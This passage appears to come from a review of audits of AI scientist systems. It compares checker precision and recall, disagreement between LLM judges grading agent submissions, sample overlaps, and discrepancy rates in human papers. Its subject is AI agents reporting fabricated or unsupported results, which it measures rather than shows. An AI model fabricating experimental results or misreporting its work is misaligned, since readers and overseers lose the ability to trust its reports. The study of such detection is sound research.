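### How strict is the checker?

Chen and colleagues tested FABSCORE with two coding agents, Claude Code running Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Codex running GPT-5.4, before choosing Claude Code for the full audit. Six people with AI research experience reviewed every fabrication that either agent reported in 30 papers. Two reviewers judged each case independently and then agreed on a verdict.

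| | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Fabrications reported | 144 | 337 |
| Confirmed by the experts | 142 | 270 |
| Precision (share confirmed) | 98.6% | 80.1% |

The high precision means that FABSCORE rarely flags a sound result as fabricated. The measured precision may be slightly too high, because the experts saw the agent's verdict and explanation while they judged. But they did not simply defer to the agent, and rejected 67 of Codex's reports using the same interface. In 54 of those cases, they thought the evidence was insufficient to call the result fabricated.

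Recall, the share of all fabrications that a checker finds, is unknown. Measuring it would have meant searching whole papers by hand, which Chen and colleagues considered too laborious. They report that Codex found 270 confirmed fabrications in the same 30 papers where Claude Code found 142. If both agents worked from the same list of results, Claude Code found at most 53 percent of the fabrications.

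Each agent may have listed the results slightly differently, and a few papers with one shared fault could account for much of the gap. But if the same ratio held for the whole collection, the overall rate would be about 40 percent instead of 21. FABSCORE's rate is probably too low under its own broad definition.

AutoSOTA provides a cleaner comparison, because Shen and colleagues ran three automated checkers, all using GPT-5.4, on the same 96 repositories they had audited by hand, and compared the results. The number of repositories each checker flagged can be calculated from its published accuracy and recall.

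| Checker | Repositories flagged | Flagged correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Audit by hand | 28 (29%) | Reference standard |
| ReAgent | 39 (41%) | 23 |
| Codex | 66 (69%) | 19 |
| Static-Audit | 94 (98%) | 28 |

Static-Audit adapts Luo and colleagues' method, which was designed to find methodological flaws rather than to compare reports with code. It flagged nearly every repository, and so caught all the inconsistent ones. A study that relied on it alone would have reported a rate of 98 percent, more than three times the hand audit's rate. Changing the checker can thus make the measured rate vary almost as widely as it does across the published literature.

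In Alfaqeeh and colleagues' held-out sample of eight papers, the measured rate of unsupported individual numbers also depended on the checking method. According to the annotators' weighted labels, about 34 percent of the numbers were unsupported. Searching the files for matching digits would have flagged only about 4 percent. Counting a number as unsupported whenever the cautious checker did not certify it would have flagged 77 percent, although most of those numbers were traceable.

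The human labels are not perfectly stable either. When the first annotator relabelled 20 numbers without seeing the earlier labels, 75 percent stayed the same. Every change was toward "wrong source", so the original labels may have been somewhat generous to the agents. A second annotator agreed with the first on 94 percent of 48 numbers, after the first had corrected four labels that broke the written rules.

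### A second judge for the benchmark

Lee and colleagues' integrity verdicts all come from GPT-6-Astra, which is also the model behind the top-scoring agent. Alfaqeeh and colleagues tested how much the verdicts depend on the choice of grader by having Claude Opus 5.5 regrade 30 of the submissions with the same prompt and criteria.

The second judge, Claude Opus 5.5, passed 12 of the 30 submissions, and the official judge, GPT-6-Astra, had passed six. They agreed on 22. Claude Opus 5.5 passed seven submissions that GPT-6-Astra had failed, and failed one that GPT-6-Astra had passed.

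The judges agreed better on which developers' agents did best. The table gives the average share of integrity criteria that each judge failed.

| Developer of the agent | Submissions | GPT-6-Astra as judge | Claude Opus 5.5 as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 8 | 3.5% | 1.3% |
| Anthropic | 13 | 16.7% | 8.1% |
| Developers of open-weight models | 9 | 27.6% | 23.9% |

Claude Opus 5.5, a judge from Anthropic, also ranked OpenAI's agents first, so favoritism by the official judge, GPT-6-Astra, is unlikely to explain their whole lead, though it could still affect the size of the gaps. Claude was more lenient than GPT-6-Astra toward all three groups, especially Anthropic's agents, but with 30 submissions this difference could easily be chance. Claude also ran in different software with different file access, and it graded most submissions only once, so its leniency may not come from the model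 alone.

The sample deliberately included submissions that had passed, so neither 6 nor 12 out of 30 can be used to estimate the overall pass rate. A crude adjustment assumes that the second judge would reverse the same proportions of passes and failures across the whole benchmark. About 50 of the 135 submissions would then pass instead of 21, and the failure rate would fall from 84 percent to a little over 60 percent. Most submissions would still fail, but the exact percentage depends on the judge as much as on the agents.

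Repeated grading cannot settle which judge is right, because a judge can be consistently too strict. In Lee and colleagues' test on 52 submissions, GPT-6-Astra reached the same integrity verdict in all four gradings for 86.5 percent of them, compared with 69.2 percent for Claude Opus 5.5.

Lee and colleagues also compared the automated grading with the opinions of the scientists who had supplied the research directions. The grading matched all 41 of the scientists' judgments on whether a paper had met its goal, and 83 percent of those on major weaknesses that the criteria covered. But the scientists answered questions about goals, weaknesses and scientific quality, not about whether the numbers matched the logs. Alfaqeeh and colleagues did not resolve the 438 criteria on which the two judges disagreed. Having people check those cases against the files would be the most direct way to find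 out how many submissions deserve to fail.

### Small samples and overlapping authors

The *MLR-Bench* figure of 80 percent comes from ten hand-picked tasks. Even if they had been a random sample, eight out of ten would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 44 to 97 percent. FABSCORE's paper-level rate of 50 percent for MLR-Agent falls within that range, so the two results do not contradict each other.

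The results in *MLR-Bench* and FABSCORE are not independent of each other either. Hui Chen and Bryan Hooi are the first and last authors of both, and MLR-Agent is their group's own system. The MLR-Agent papers assessed in the two studies may also overlap. The names in FABSCORE's validation sample show three different coding agents working on the same 2025 workshop topic, so its 30 MLR-Agent papers probably cover far fewer than 30 topics, and possibly the same ten tasks as *MLR-Bench*.

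The researchers' own system did worst of the three automated ones, so this overlap doesn't suggest that they were protecting it. But researchers who propose a new detector benefit when it finds a large problem, and system developers benefit when an audit finds a small one. Both kinds of group have audited FARS, and the reviews organized by its developers, Tang and colleagues, roughly agree with FABSCORE. This makes the low rate for FARS one of the better-supported figures, even though both samples have gaps.

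Selection affects the samples in other ways:

- **Released code.** FABSCORE covers the 27 accepted Agents4Science papers with available code, and the conference accepted 48. The other 21 could be better or worse.
- **Showcase papers.** The AI Scientist papers in FABSCORE's validation sample include the two-branch diffusion paper and the writing-style paper that the system's developers had highlighted in 2024. If the full set of 30 leans toward such examples, its rate may be lower than for ordinary output. FARS is different in this respect, because Tang and colleagues kept weak papers and failures in the public collection.
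- **Shared tasks.** The 135 submissions in Lee and colleagues' benchmark come from nine agents and 15 tasks, so they contain less information than 135 unrelated papers would.
- **Surrounding software.** Alfaqeeh and colleagues report that the benchmark's check for whether an agent had finished failed to run much more often for some Claude-based agents than for others. Part of the difference between agents may therefore come from the software around the models.

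### How often do human papers have the same faults?

A rate of 30 or 50 percent means little without a comparison. Human researchers also publish papers that do not match their code. In *SciCoQA*, Baumgärtner and Gurevych (2026) collected examples of these mismatches to test whether language models can find them. They searched user complaints on public code repositories and 171 reports by researchers who had tried to reproduce a published paper. They confirmed 92 discrepancies in 72 papers, mostly in AI research.

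In one example, a paper describes a network layer that scales and shifts its input by two learned amounts, but the code first squeezes both amounts into the range from 0 to 1, which the paper does not mention. In 55 percent of the cases, the code does something different from what the paper describes. In the rest, either the paper or the code leaves out an important step.

This collection does not give a rate for human papers in general. Fifty of the discrepancies come from the 171 reproduction reports, so at most 29 percent of those reports contributed any. But the people who wrote the reports recorded what they happened to notice, and nobody had asked them to compare every line of code with the paper.

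Closer checking finds many more discrepancies. Baumgärtner and Gurevych took 20 papers already known to have a discrepancy, had three language models propose others, and kept the ones they could confirm. Together with the known discrepancies, the total was 129, or more than six per paper. The average for all papers is probably lower, because every paper in this sample was already known to have a discrepancy, but the result shows that a count based on complaints can miss most discrepancies.

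Their results also suggest that automated audits of AI-written papers miss many mismatches. The best of 22 models found only 46.7 percent of the 92 real discrepancies. Those models read the paper and code in one pass and could not run anything. FABSCORE's agent can repeatedly read files and run code, so it may do better, and newer models may too.

The definitions rule out a direct comparison with FABSCORE. Baumgärtner and Gurevych exclude ordinary bugs, and they ignore a wrong default setting if users can change it to match the paper. They also count discrepancies, while FABSCORE counts results, so the unmentioned squeezing step counts only once in their collection. Under FABSCORE's rules, a conflict between the described model and the code can make every result from that model an experiment fabrication. If a human paper reported 48 results, all from that network, its claim-level fabrication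 rate could be 100 percent even though its authors ran every experiment.

Human researchers often update their code after a paper appears, which Baumgärtner and Gurevych name as one harmless source of discrepancies between paper and code. The audits of AI scientist systems mostly examine files saved with the paper, so later updates are less likely to explain the discrepancies they find.

The best-known rate of human reporting errors comes from Nuijten and colleagues' study of psychology papers, which found at least one inconsistent *p*-value in about half of the papers. The sample was very large, but statcheck, the software it used, checks only the text. It cannot detect whether an experiment took place, and an invented result with consistent statistics would pass. The closest counterpart in the AI audits is a reviewer noticing that a table contradicts the text.

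The share of human-written papers with a problem is also well above zero, at least when any mismatch or wrong number counts as one. The human figures do not establish whether AI scientist systems are better or worse than people, and neither source measures how often human authors replace an experiment with simulated values. A fair comparison would apply the same checker to human and AI machine learning papers on similar topics, with code saved at submission, and would hide who wrote each paper. It could start with the papers behind the 171 reproduction reports, because other researchers have already tried to run their code.
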